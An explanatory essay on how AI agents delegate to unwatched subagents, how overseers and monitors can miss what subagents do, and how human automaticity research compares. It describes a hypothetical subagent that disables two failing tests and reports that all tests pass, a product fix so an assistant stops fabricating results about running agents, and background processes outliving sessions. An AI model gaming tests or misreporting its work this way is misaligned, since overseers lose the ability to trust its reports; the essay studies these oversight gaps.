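# Overseeing the subtasks and subagents that an AI agent delegates without watching them

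## What it means to delegate work without watching it

Delegating work without watching it means handing over a piece of work and learning how it went only from the result. People do this with practised skills. After enough repetition, they can drive or type with little attention to the separate movements, which psychologists call automaticity. AI agents do something similar when they pass part of a task to another agent and read only what that agent sends back.

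In a capture error, a familiar routine takes over from the less familiar action that a person intended. For example, a driver means to stop at a shop on the way home from work, which requires turning off the usual road at one junction. The driver is thinking about something else, goes straight on, and remembers the shop only on reaching the driveway.

Suppose a coding agent has to change how a program stores dates. It starts three other agents: one to find every place where the program handles a date, one to edit those places, and one to run the tests. Each sends back a closing message. The third agent reports that all tests pass, and the coding agent goes on to its next job. If the third agent got that result by switching off two failing tests, the coding agent will not know unless the third agent says so in its closing message.

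The driver and the coding agent both learned the outcome without following the steps. But the driver could have paid attention at the junction, while the coding agent had no way to see the steps.

### What happens when an agent delegates

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model with tools that let it search the web, read files or run commands. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop" in its 2025 account *How we built our multi-agent research system*. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into a thought, an action and an observation. The model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and receives the result as text, then begins the next thought.

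Every round adds to the context, which is the text the model can see at a given moment. A context has a maximum size, and Zhu and colleagues note that reasoning gets worse well before it is full, because old search results and abandoned ideas crowd out relevant information. The model cannot check anything that is not in its context. The transcript, by contrast, is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, plus its reasoning if the system keeps it.

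Delegation is one more tool call inside this loop. The agent that splits up the task is the orchestrator, and the agent it starts is a subagent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the process runs as follows, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*:

1. The orchestrator writes a brief, a message that summarises the subtask.
2. A new context opens. It holds the brief, the subagent's own standing instructions and some facts about the working environment. The earlier conversation with the user is missing, and so are the files that the orchestrator has already read.
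3. The subagent runs its own loop in that context, with its own set of tools.
4. The subagent writes a report, and the report enters the orchestrator's context.

Everything from the third step stays with the subagent, and "only its final message returns to the parent", as Anthropic writes in a guide for developers.

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, give the same process a compact notation. Their system does web research, and they write a subagent's whole run as

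$$H^{\text{sub}} = (b, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_S, a_S, o_S), r)$$

where *b* is the brief, each triple is one round of thought, action and observation, and *r* is the report. The orchestrator's own observation for that step is simply *r*. The subagent may have gone through five rounds or eighty; the orchestrator gets one item either way, and a model composed that item.

Lan and colleagues treat delegation as a kind of compression. The orchestrator compresses what it knows into a brief, and the subagent compresses what it did into a report. Either handoff can lose information. A rule can weaken or disappear on its way to the subagent (constraint drift), and the report can describe work that the transcript shows the subagent did not do (overclaiming).

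None of this requires a second model. In *SearchSwarm*, the subagents are the same model as the orchestrator, running in fresh contexts. Their steps are hidden from the orchestrator because the text isn't in its context, not because the models differ.

Claude Code has one partial exception, the fork, which is a subagent that inherits the entire conversation so far. A fork therefore doesn't have to rely on a thin brief. However, the parent still receives only the final result, and the fork's tool calls stay out of its context.

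### Why developers build agents this way

Orchestrators usually delegate without watching because their context is limited. A subagent can read forty web pages to find one date, and only one sentence has to enter the orchestrator's context instead of forty pages. Lan and colleagues say such searching uses many tokens (words or pieces of words) but is "cognitively shallow", and they want to keep the orchestrator's context for planning and judgment. They gave the orchestrator room for 128,000 tokens and each subagent 64,000. After training on examples of good delegation, their model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, compared with 43.4 for the model they started from. The starting model had no way of managing its context, so it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from delegation itself.

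Another reason to delegate is to save time. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the lead agent started three to five subagents at once and each subagent used several tools at once, which together cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. A lead agent with subagents also beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, though much of that gain may come from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance, and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times as many for a single agent. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also attributes many of the improvements to using more tokens, which separate contexts make possible.

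A developer can save money by sending simple subtasks to a cheaper model, but delegation tends to raise the total cost. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on office-style tasks, once with subagents and once alone, and found that delegation generally cost more. With subagents, most of the open-weight models were more successful and faster, while the closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse. According to the paper, some delegation was wasted on subtasks that the orchestrator could have done itself or had already handed out.

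When delegation helps, it helps partly because the orchestrator doesn't watch the subagent's work. For example, one of Anthropic's sample requests asks for a subagent to run a test suite and "report only the failing tests". An orchestrator that read every line of every subagent's work would still finish faster, but it would no longer save context. So reading everything is not a serious remedy for the orchestrator, though it might be for someone else.

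### Waiting, not waiting, and work that outlasts the agent

An orchestrator can stop and wait for its subagent. In the 2025 research system, the lead agent always waited for each batch of subagents to finish. It could not steer them in the meantime, and one slow search sometimes held it up.

The orchestrator can also keep working while its subagents run. Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026) announced that subagents in Claude Code now run in the background by default, and the orchestrator picks up their results as they arrive. In an ordinary interactive session, Claude currently cannot choose to wait for a subagent unless the user changes a setting.

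The orchestrator sees a report in both cases, but now there is a period before the report arrives when it may have to answer questions about the work. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists an improvement on 15 July that makes Claude give the status of agents that are still running and wait for them to finish "instead of fabricating results". The entry gives no count of how often Claude had fabricated results.

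A subagent can also start subagents of its own, which makes it an orchestrator too. By default, it waits for their reports before writing its own. If a third-layer subagent finds a fault in a payment module, then the subagent, its parent and its grandparent must each include the fault in their reports before the top orchestrator can act on it, because the top orchestrator reads only the grandparent's report.

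An agent can also delegate work to background processes, which are scripts, scheduled jobs or other agents that keep running while the first agent does something else. These are easy to forget because some of them run without an agent.

- A background subagent in Claude Code can finish its turn and leave a command running. When the command ends, the notice goes to the subagent, and not to the orchestrator above it.
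- Since 29 June 2026, long-running commands survive a stop or restart of the session that launched them, as Anthropic notes in the changelog.
- Some work moves to the background without a decision by anyone. Since November, a shell command that a background subagent is running moves there after three minutes.
- In *SemaClaw*, a scheduled task can be a plain notification, a script, an agent, or a script combined with an agent. The purpose is to spend model time only where a task needs reasoning, so a task that is purely a script runs with no model looking at it.

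Status displays can add to the confusion. Since a change on 13 May, Claude Code's session list moves an agent to "Completed" when its work is finished, even if a shell it started is still running. That is a reasonable way to sort a list, but a person could wrongly take "Completed" to mean that nothing is still running.

### How widely and how deeply agents delegate

Ding and colleagues name Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor as mainstream products that support delegation to subagents. The limits on this delegation have changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in its release notes for 8–12 June that subagents in Claude Code can start their own subagents, in chains up to five levels deep. Anthropic set the cap "to prevent runaway concurrent trees".

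| Date in 2026 | Change in Claude Code |
| :- | :- |
| 28 May | Workflows can run tens to hundreds of agents in the background |
| 10 June | Subagents can start subagents, up to five levels deep |
| 17 July | A session can start at most 200 subagents by default |
| 21 July | Nesting is off by default; at most 20 subagents run at once |
| 24 July | Nesting is on again, to a depth of three |
| 7 August | The limit of 200 per session is gone |

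As of November, subagents can by default be nested up to three layers below the main conversation, and up to 20 can run at once, with no limit on the total over a session. Workflows have separate limits, and the product's "ultracode" mode is exempt from the limit of 20. Anthropic introduced a session limit of 200 to stop runaway delegation loops, then dropped it three weeks later so that long sessions could keep starting new agents. These settings restrict how much an orchestrator can start but do not help it monitor what it has started.

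Other systems set different limits on delegation. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people connect to their email, calendars and files, lets subagents nest up to five levels deep by default, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. *SearchSwarm* allows a single level. The test system in *MS-Eval* allows up to 128 subagents at once.

These are upper limits, and typical use may be far below them. Ding and colleagues judged that an agent should delegate in 89 of their 166 tasks and could work efficiently alone in the other 77. Their annotation favoured running work in parallel and keeping exploration out of the main context, so it leans towards delegating. It also measures where delegation should help, not how often agents delegate.

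Subagents increasingly check work too. Since July, the code review command in Claude Code has run as a background subagent with its own context (Anthropic, 2026). It starts only when the user asks for it. The main agent receives the findings but does not see how the reviewer reached them or which files it skipped.

### Two questions to keep apart

An overseer is a person or automated system, outside the agent, whose job is to notice and stop unwanted actions. A monitor is an automated overseer, usually another model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. When an agent has overseers, "nobody was watching" can mean that something escaped the delegating agent's own checks or that it escaped the overseers' checks.

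The answers differ because the orchestrator and the overseer have different information. The orchestrator has the subagents' reports, while an overseer can also read their transcripts. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file, keeps it for 30 days by default, and lets a user open it while the subagent is still running. In the date change example, the coding agent can't see the two disabled tests, but they are recorded in a file on the same machine, which a person or monitor still has to read.

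An overseer can also see as little as the orchestrator, or less. A monitor that reads only the orchestrator's transcript sees the same three closing messages and will be fooled by the same omission. A person who approves a long run of harmless requests may stop reading them, a pattern known as automation complacency. The orchestrator sometimes catches problems that an overseer would miss. If two subagents return different figures for the same quantity, the orchestrator is well placed to notice, while a monitor that looks for forbidden commands would not be checking for mismatched figures.

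The usual measure for a monitor or reviewer is the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The orchestrator's miss rate can be multiplied by the monitor's only if the two fail independently. In that case, if each misses one harmful action in ten, one in a hundred should get past both. But if the monitor reads only the report that misled the orchestrator, the figure could be close to one in ten.

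## What people stop checking once a skill is automatic

Psychologists contrast automatic action with controlled action, which takes attention and effort, as when a learner driver thinks about the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever one at a time. In *The perils of automaticity*, Toner, Montero and Moran (2015) quote a definition of automatic processes as fast, stimulus-driven and showing "a lack of intention, attention and awareness". Psychologists disagree about how often a practised action has all of these properties.

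### How practice makes an action automatic

In classic experiments published in 1977, Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider had people search briefly displayed groups of characters for targets. For some people, the targets always came from one set of characters and the distractors from another. With enough practice, these people found a target about as fast among many characters as among few. For others, a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, and their searches stayed slow and effortful however long they practised. So repetition makes an action automatic only when the same situation consistently requires the same response.

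Shiffrin and Schneider then swapped the two sets, so the old distractors became the targets. People who had practised with the consistent sets now did worse than they had as beginners, and needed a lot of retraining to recover. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, describe a theory of skill that fits these findings. According to the theory, a practised person stops working through the steps and retrieves the whole action from memory as a unit, and can then no longer change it at will.

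People put up with checking less because they gain a lot from automatic skills. A tennis player who doesn't have to think about the backhand can think about where the ball should land. Toner and colleagues point out that strong chess players take in the relations between all the pieces at once, while weaker players work through them one piece at a time.

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, explains automatic actions in terms of schemas, which are organised pieces of knowledge that can direct movement. The intention to drive home is a parent schema that activates many child schemas, for braking, keeping to a speed, following the route and so on. Each child schema has a level of activation and a set of conditions that trigger it. A very active schema can be triggered even when the situation matches its conditions rather poorly. Once the driver has formed the intention, the child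 schemas mostly run themselves, and the driver has to pay attention only at what Norman calls "critical choice points".

Norman developed this account with Tim Shallice, and their model has two layers. In the lower layer, routines compete without supervision, and the most strongly activated one suppresses the others. The upper layer, a supervisory attentional system, becomes involved when a person is planning, fixing a problem, doing something unfamiliar or dangerous, or resisting a strong habit. It can only influence movement indirectly, by strengthening one routine or weakening another. If it is occupied with something else when two routines compete, the stronger habit wins.

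### Where slips come from

Norman looked at roughly 1,000 incidents and sorted them by the point at which the process went wrong. About 200 came from his own collection. The rest included slips that the psychologist James Reason had gathered and reports of pilots' errors.

| Source of the slip | What goes wrong | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Forming the intention | The person misreads the situation or leaves the action underspecified | Putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening |
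| Activating schemas | An unwanted schema becomes active, or a needed one fades | Counting photocopies "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after playing cards |
| Triggering schemas | The right schema goes off at the wrong moment, or never | A runner who is counting steps answers "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |

Capture errors are failures of activation. The driver who forgot to stop at the shop made one, and Norman gives almost the same example, in which he means to drive to the fish store but finds himself "home, fishless".

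The two routes are nearly identical, so when the driver sets out, he activates the schemas for his usual route home and adds one for the detour. The familiar schemas then control the driving while he talks to a passenger or listens to the radio. He doesn't use the detour schema on the way, so its activation fades. At the junction where the routes split, he needs to check where he is going today, but the junction looks the same as it does every other evening, and nothing there reminds him to check. Going straight on and turning off both fit the scene, but he goes straight on because that schema is now much more active.

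This kind of slip can kill people. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes a bus crash in Wales in the summer of 1982. A driver took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. The driver told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." The drive was otherwise normal, but he needed to check which kind of bus he was driving before he reached the bridge. Reason warns against assuming that a disaster must come from a monumental blunder, because the same slip in a kitchen would only be embarrassing.

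Reason, who had volunteers keep diaries of their everyday slips, calls capture errors strong habit intrusions and puts them at about 40% of all absent-minded slips. The intruding routine is usually one that the person has done often and recently, in a similar place, with similar objects. The typical setting is a kitchen, bathroom or office where nothing much changes. Reason lists several situations that bring intrusions on:

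- a new goal requires a departure from an established routine
- local conditions have changed, and a familiar sequence needs adjusting
- the person walks into a familiar place with no clear purpose and, for instance, starts brushing their teeth
- something in the scene resembles a familiar one, as when a library user pulled out a wallet at the exit turnstile

The 40% figure is less reliable than it looks. Norman refused to give percentages for his own collection because observers choose what to write down and the records are incomplete. A diary can contain only slips that somebody noticed, so it probably undercounts omissions. Reason nevertheless considers omissions the most common type of error, since a step can drop out at any stage from planning to the final check. Norman explains that omissions are hard to find because, when a person forgets both the action and the intention, little is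 left to alert that person or an onlooker. A driver who forgets to buy fish on the way home will probably remember at dinner, but someone who forgets a phone call that nobody was expecting may never find out.

### Why the check fails at the choice point

According to Norman and Reason, the driver at the junction fails to make a check because his or her attention is elsewhere when it is needed. Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, give a different explanation. They built a neural network that performs everyday sequences, such as making coffee, with no hierarchy of schemas and no separate checking system. The network keeps a record of the task so far, spread across its internal units, and selects each action from that record and the current scene. When it makes a slip, the record has already become corrupted, so the slip comes from losing the information a check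 would have used rather than from skipping the check.

Making coffee with cream and sugar shows the difference. Once the cream is in, the next step depends on whether the sugar is in too, but the sugar doesn't affect how a person pours and stirs the cream. The network's record of the sugar is therefore weakest in the middle of adding cream, and a disturbance is most likely to destroy it then. The error appears only when it is time to choose the next step. So the network predicts that an interruption halfway through a subtask does more harm than one right at the end. If slips came from missed checks, an interruption at the end should do more harm, because that is when the check is due.

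Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested the prediction on 22 students, four of whom came back for a second session. In each session, a student made 50 cups of instant coffee, varying the order of cream and sugar. On 80% of the cups, the experimenter called "Freeze!" and held up a card with a subtraction problem about money, after which the student went back to the coffee. Half of these interruptions came just after the student had poured an ingredient, and half as the student finished stirring it in.

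Nobody went on to a wrong step on the 270 uninterrupted cups. The error rate was 0.9% after interruptions at the end of a subtask and 4.0% after interruptions in the middle. Students added a second sugar or a second cream, or reached to hand over the cup with no sugar in it.

There were only 23 errors, made by seven of the 22 students, and the experimenters wanted to see the result replicated. However, all seven made relatively more errors after interruptions in the middle, which is hard to explain by missed checks alone. It is less clear how far the result applies to the driver at the junction, who was not interrupted with arithmetic. Preoccupation may well use up attention at the critical moment, while interruptions damage the record. Either way, someone who stops at the choice point and asks the right question can still get the answer wrong.

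Memory Key's *Even tiny interruptions can double or treble work errors* (2013) summarises an experiment in which 300 people carried out a fixed sequence of steps on a computer, each with its own rule. Three-second interruptions doubled the rate of sequence errors, and four-second interruptions tripled it.

Extra attention can also cause slips. After an interruption, people tend to ask themselves how far they had got. Reason says they will repeat a step if they think they have done less than they have, and skip one if they think they have done more. He also thinks some inattention is necessary for a practised action to go smoothly, and advises against concentrating on your feet while running downstairs two steps at a time. So it is better to check only at the few points where a familiar sequence could continue in more than one way.

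### Losing awareness of the steps

When a skill becomes automatic, a person might lose awareness of the steps, stop detecting errors in them, or become unable to intervene. Experiments can separate these losses, although writers on automaticity often treat them as one. Awareness seems to be lost most easily.

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead of them on a graphic tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a line from a computer screen instead. On some trials the computer tilted that line 2 to 10 degrees to the left or right, and people moved their hand the opposite way to keep the line they saw straight. After each trial they said which direction their hand had taken. They grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and only four of the 13 gave answers in the correct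 direction. They also did poorly in a second session, when they answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed.

So these people were correcting a deviation they barely knew about. Castiello and colleagues had found something similar in 1991, using a target that jumped unexpectedly while people were reaching for it. The hand began a suitable correction about 300 milliseconds before the person was aware of the jump.

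Both experiments show that people generally know little about the details of their own movements. Neither included skill training, so they don't show how much of that ignorance comes from practice.

In experiments published in 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists type words while watching the result on a screen. The computer sometimes inserted errors into words the typists had typed correctly, and it corrected some of the errors they had made. When Logan and Crump asked the typists how they had done, the typists largely relied on the screen, taking the blame for inserted errors and the credit for corrected ones.

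Their typing speed, though, depended on what they had actually typed. Typists slow down briefly after hitting a wrong key, and these typists did so after their real errors, including those the computer had hidden, but not after errors the computer had inserted. Logan and Crump concluded that typing involves two control loops: an outer loop for choosing words and checking the result on the screen, and an inner loop for making keystrokes and checking them by the feel of the fingers on the keys.

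The typists were therefore no longer reliably aware of their errors, though some part of the skill still detected them. This matters to anyone who relies on people's accounts of their own work, because a typist who says "I got that one right" may be sincerely reporting what appeared on the screen.

### Losing the ability to notice an error

Norman had argued decades earlier that a skilled action needs checks at several levels. To notice an error, a person has to compare what they intended with what happened, and both must be described in the same terms. "Drive home" cannot be compared directly with "right hand down, left hand up". A speaker might separately check loudness, pronunciation, choice of word and meaning. A speaker who checks only pronunciation can notice that they said a word badly, but not that they said the wrong word.

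Norman describes a van driver who noticed that the passenger-side mirror was out of position and asked the passenger to "adjust the window". The passenger was confused and asked what to do, and the driver repeated the request. This happened several times. In Norman's analysis, the driver was checking that the word "window" was spoken properly, which it was every time.

Capture errors are hard to notice for the same reason. The driver who forgets the fish stays in lane and brakes on time all the way home, so every check on the quality of the driving passes. Only a check on the destination would reveal the error, and practiced drivers rarely make that check.

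A person may also believe that they are checking when they are not. Toner and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Bilalić and colleagues asked expert chess players to find the shortest route to checkmate in a position that had two, a familiar sequence of five moves and a less familiar one of three. After spotting the familiar sequence, the players reported that they were still looking for something better. Eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had, so their search had more or less stopped. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a known solution gets in the way of a better one. People in the typing experiments made the opposite mistake and failed to report checks that were taking place.

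Still, people catch many of their slips. Of the 23 errors in the coffee experiment, five were reaches that the student broke off and redirected. People notice other slips much later, by luck. One person in Norman's collection poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and realised the mistake only when they went to pour coffee and found the remains of the juice. Norman did not always have a record of how a slip was discovered, so we cannot tell from his collection what proportion people catch in time.

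### Losing the ability to intervene

People can notice a slip and still be unable to stop it. Norman mentions slips that people catch just before they happen, but too late to hold back the movement. In other cases the person knows the new action but performs the old one anyway. Paul Fitts and Michael Posner described pilots who had learned the controls of one cockpit and then moved to another. In emergencies, some went back to the old movements, with catastrophic results. Toner and colleagues repeat the story and note that it is anecdotal, but they also cite a 1975 laboratory study by Mannell and Duthie, who gave people a lever task along with a visual task that took up their attention. People who had already practiced a lever response until it was automatic made substantially more errors than people who hadn't, even though they tried to suppress the old response.

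Enough practice might seem to make an action run whether or not the person wants it to. The standard test of this idea comes from work with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unpleasant or stops supplying it. A moderately trained rat presses less, but a rat with long training may keep pressing, in which case the pressing is defined as a habit.

The test has mostly failed to show habits in people. According to Du, Krakauer and Haith (2022), in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*, people readily adjust when a reward loses its value, even after much repetition. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that tried to induce habits by overtraining, and none found that longer training made people less sensitive to the change in value. Du and colleagues consider whether people never form such habits in the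 laboratory, or form them but suppress them better than rats do. They also point out problems with the test. Rats develop habits of this kind only in very restricted conditions, with one possible response and one reward, and people may not care about the reward to begin with, especially if it is a picture on a screen.

A 2019 experiment by Hardwick, Krakauer, Haith and colleagues supports the suppression explanation. People learned which key to press for each of several symbols, practised for days, and then had to learn new keys for some of the symbols. When they had time to prepare, they pressed the new keys. When the experimenters forced them to respond sooner, they often pressed the old ones. The old habit was still there, but people could suppress it if they had a little more time.

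These results suggest that people can still intervene after a skill becomes automatic, but that doing so depends on having time and spare attention. That fits the pilots, who went back to the old controls in emergencies. It also means that a person who seems free of a habit in a calm test may return to it under time pressure.

Psychologists also disagree about whether habits depend on goals. On the traditional view, a habit links a stimulus directly to a response and no longer depends on a goal. Du and colleagues doubt that this covers everything people call a habit, since someone with a habit of going to the gym doesn't work out every time they pass the building. They propose that an action results from a series of intermediate steps, any of which can become habitual while the others stay flexible. For example, someone whose phone has rearranged its icons may deliberately choose an app that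 serves their goal, but still tap the place where it used to be. Only the step from choosing the app to choosing where to tap was habitual.

This may be the most useful idea in the dispute, because it removes the need to classify a whole activity as automatic or controlled.

 

### Whether experts stop checking

The debate over what experts pay attention to has relied mostly on studies of golfers. In 2001 Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers to write down what they remembered of the last putt in a series. The novices reported about two more mechanical steps, such as the grip and the swing, than the experts did. Beilock and Carr concluded that experts putt without attending to each step, and so remember little of what they did.

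Arsal and colleagues object to the method. Golfers were told to describe the putt so that a friend could repeat it, which encourages them to explain more than to remember. They also wrote after a delay and could fill gaps from their general knowledge of golf. They had already taken at least 70 putts, whereas a golfer in a competition gets one attempt from each spot.

In their own experiment, 52 golfers thought aloud while putting. The more skilled half had an average handicap of about 4 and the less skilled half about 23 (lower is better). Each golfer putted twice in a row from about one metre and twice in a row from about two metres. The better golfers voiced more relevant thoughts per putt (5.97, against 4.08 for the others), the opposite of what we would expect if skill removed the need to think. They also voiced more thoughts on the first putt from a new spot than on the repeat, while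 the weaker golfers showed no significant difference. Thinking aloud made the golfers slower but did not significantly change how many putts they holed.

The extra thoughts were largely about strategy, such as the distance and the path of the ball. Better golfers voiced about 1.5 thoughts about strategy per putt, and weaker golfers about 0.7. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned mechanics, and both averaged less than one such thought per putt. The recordings covered roughly 20 seconds for each putt, most of it preparation. So the experiment is good evidence against the idea that experts putt mindlessly, but it doesn't show that they monitor the stroke while making it.

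Other experiments suggest that such monitoring hurts performance. In 2002, Beilock and colleagues told experienced golfers to attend to one component of the stroke, which the experimenters had chosen, and their putting got worse. In 2011, Toner and Moran let expert golfers choose what to adjust, and their putting did not suffer. Perhaps experts can attend to their movements without doing worse, as long as they pick the right thing.

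Toner and colleagues argue that experts have to keep monitoring in dangerous or changing conditions. They cite an acrobat who relaxed when a routine felt almost finished and immediately made an error. Elite freeskiers reported judging their rotation in mid-air to decide whether to adjust a trick. A mountain biker who did not check the speed before a steep drop fell off the bike. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and the drawing and typing experiments give some reason to distrust people's accounts of how they control their movements. The interviews are better evidence of what performers monitor, such as speed or position, than of how they correct it.

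In *Cognition in Skilled Action*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) propose a middle position called meshed control, in which thinking contributes to almost all skilled action, though unevenly. Arsal and colleagues illustrate this with driving. Braking stays much the same from day to day and needs little thought, while traffic keeps changing and needs a lot. In *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, Christensen and Bicknell report a field study of a learner mountain biker coping with major changes in technique and equipment. The rider solved problems while riding, making adjustments that Christensen and Bicknell consider too large for automatic mechanisms alone.

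The disagreement comes partly from studying different activities. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who co-wrote the putting study, held that people let everyday tasks become automatic because they only want to do them well enough, while experts who are trying to improve resist this because they need to keep control of whatever they are trying to change. Slips of action happen mainly in everyday tasks, so a champion golfer may think hard about every putt and still forget an errand on the drive home.

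### What is well supported

The evidence is strongest for routine tasks in familiar surroundings, where people pay little attention to the separate steps and tend to slip at points where a familiar sequence could continue in more than one way. Case collections and experiments both show this, although there is no reliable estimate of how often such slips occur. It is also well established that people report the details of their own actions inaccurately. The drawing, typing and chess experiments all found this, using quite different methods.

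The evidence that practice takes away a person's ability to intervene is much weaker. People can usually override a habit if they notice the need and have the time. Under all the rival theories of expertise, skilled people develop better plans. The theories differ over how much control experts keep over the mechanics, and the putting experiments have not settled that.

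## How far the human pattern applies to an AI agent

An AI agent can have three things that resemble a human habit: a routine its model learned in training, a script it leaves running, and a subagent it doesn't watch. The comparison is closest for learned routines, which can take over when a problem looks familiar, and weakest for subagents.

| | Human habit | Routine inside a model | Script left running | Subagent |
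| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Awareness of the steps | Low | The model's account may not match its computation | None | The subagent has its steps in context, the orchestrator doesn't |
| Error detection | Partial, sometimes without awareness | Partial, mostly in models that reason first | Only the checks someone wrote into it | Can check its own work, but may not |
| Ability to intervene | Good, given time and attention | Uneven: a model may note a problem and carry on | From outside only | From inside or outside |
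| Flexibility | Moderate | High, with a pull towards familiar versions | None beyond its code | High |
| Record left behind | Almost none | Written reasoning, which may be incomplete | A log, if someone set one up | A transcript |

### Familiar patterns inside a model

A model makes something like a capture error when it answers the original version of a well-known problem that someone has altered. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested this with 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. In the Fibonacci puzzle, for example, the solver works out how many rabbits will descend from one breeding pair. In the altered version the pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. One reasoning model interpreted the infertility as temporary and worked out the usual sequence. A model that was told a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi treated the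 sentence as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

A model might fail such a puzzle because it misread the question. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues had a second model check whether the early reasoning reflected the altered condition, and measured accuracy only on the attempts that passed. On the puzzles, Qwen3-235B got 74% of these attempts right when it answered without extended reasoning and 38% when it reasoned first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80% to 66%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

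The researchers also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy dropped sharply only once about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on. So a model can start with the right condition and lose it partway through, which resembles Botvinick and Plaut's corrupted record more than a missed check.

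The familiar routine is also useful, as it is in people. Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original competition problems and 30% of the altered ones. When the researchers cut its reasoning short, it solved 51% of the altered problems but only 29% of the originals. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found a similar weakness on school-level problems, where small changes often reduced performance by more than half.

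Those models are now old, but newer ones make related mistakes. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measuring how strongly each model preferred one answer. For comparison, they asked the same question about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

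In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both destinations. Distance would not have mattered for the car wash if a model had accounted for the need to bring the car. Instead, that need only shifted the whole curve towards driving. Six models recommended walking for short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh always recommended driving, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. This pattern resembles the competition between routines in Norman and Shallice's lower layer.

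Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. For example, someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, usually respected the condition when it applied. However, they behaved as if it applied in 12–39% of trials where it didn't, compared with 10% for human raters. The human figure is a little low because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters agreed. Models still missed the condition most often when an object had to be at the destination. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving an average of only 46% of the time.

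Capture therefore explains only some of these errors. A model that recommends driving to buy a gift card is being overcautious, but it would get full marks on a test made up only of trick questions.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests are surrounded by numbers that prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. The researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed, so these figures don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

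When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, models could usually supply it. Some models also pointed out the problem during the task and carried out the request anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the requests. This differs from a capture error, such as a driver forgetting to stop for fish, where the person doesn't point out the mistake while making it. The difference is useful to an overseer because the model has put the problem in writing.

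### What repetition does to an agent

People form habits through practice, but a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. An agent that has run the same test suite a thousand times is no more practised than on the first run, unless a developer retrains it or gives it a memory of earlier runs. Within a session, though, the agent's earlier actions stay in its context and can influence its later ones.

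Agents act in regular sequences. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2026) recorded 322 runs, with 6,014 tool calls in total, of an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. The entropy of the next tool call, a measure of how hard it is to predict, was 3.50 bits with no information about earlier calls, 2.52 bits given the previous call, and 1.93 bits given the previous two. Knowing the previous two calls thus cut the uncertainty from the equivalent of about eleven equally likely tools to about four. In 88.7% of cases, the agent looked around after moving to a new place.

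Looking around in a new room is sensible, though Jia and Li call it inertia. The figures show that the agent is predictable, but not that a routine displaced a better action. To find capture errors, an experimenter would have to pick out situations where the usual next step is wrong and count how often the agent takes it.

AutoTool uses this regularity to run the next tool call without calling the model when it can predict that tool call with enough confidence. This cut the number of model calls by roughly 15–25%, with little change in progress on most of the tests. Jia and Li limited these predicted tool calls to 30% of all actions and never allowed two in a row, so the model could soon take the result of each one into account.

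Repetition can also make an agent worse. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that models imitate their own earlier turns. As a session goes on, a model attends more to its previous responses, especially to the words at the same position in them. Periodically deleting older turns raised Qwen3-8B's average score across eight simulated environments from 54.4 to 68.9, and Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini also improved. These are small or old models, and Qwen3-8B ran without extended reasoning.

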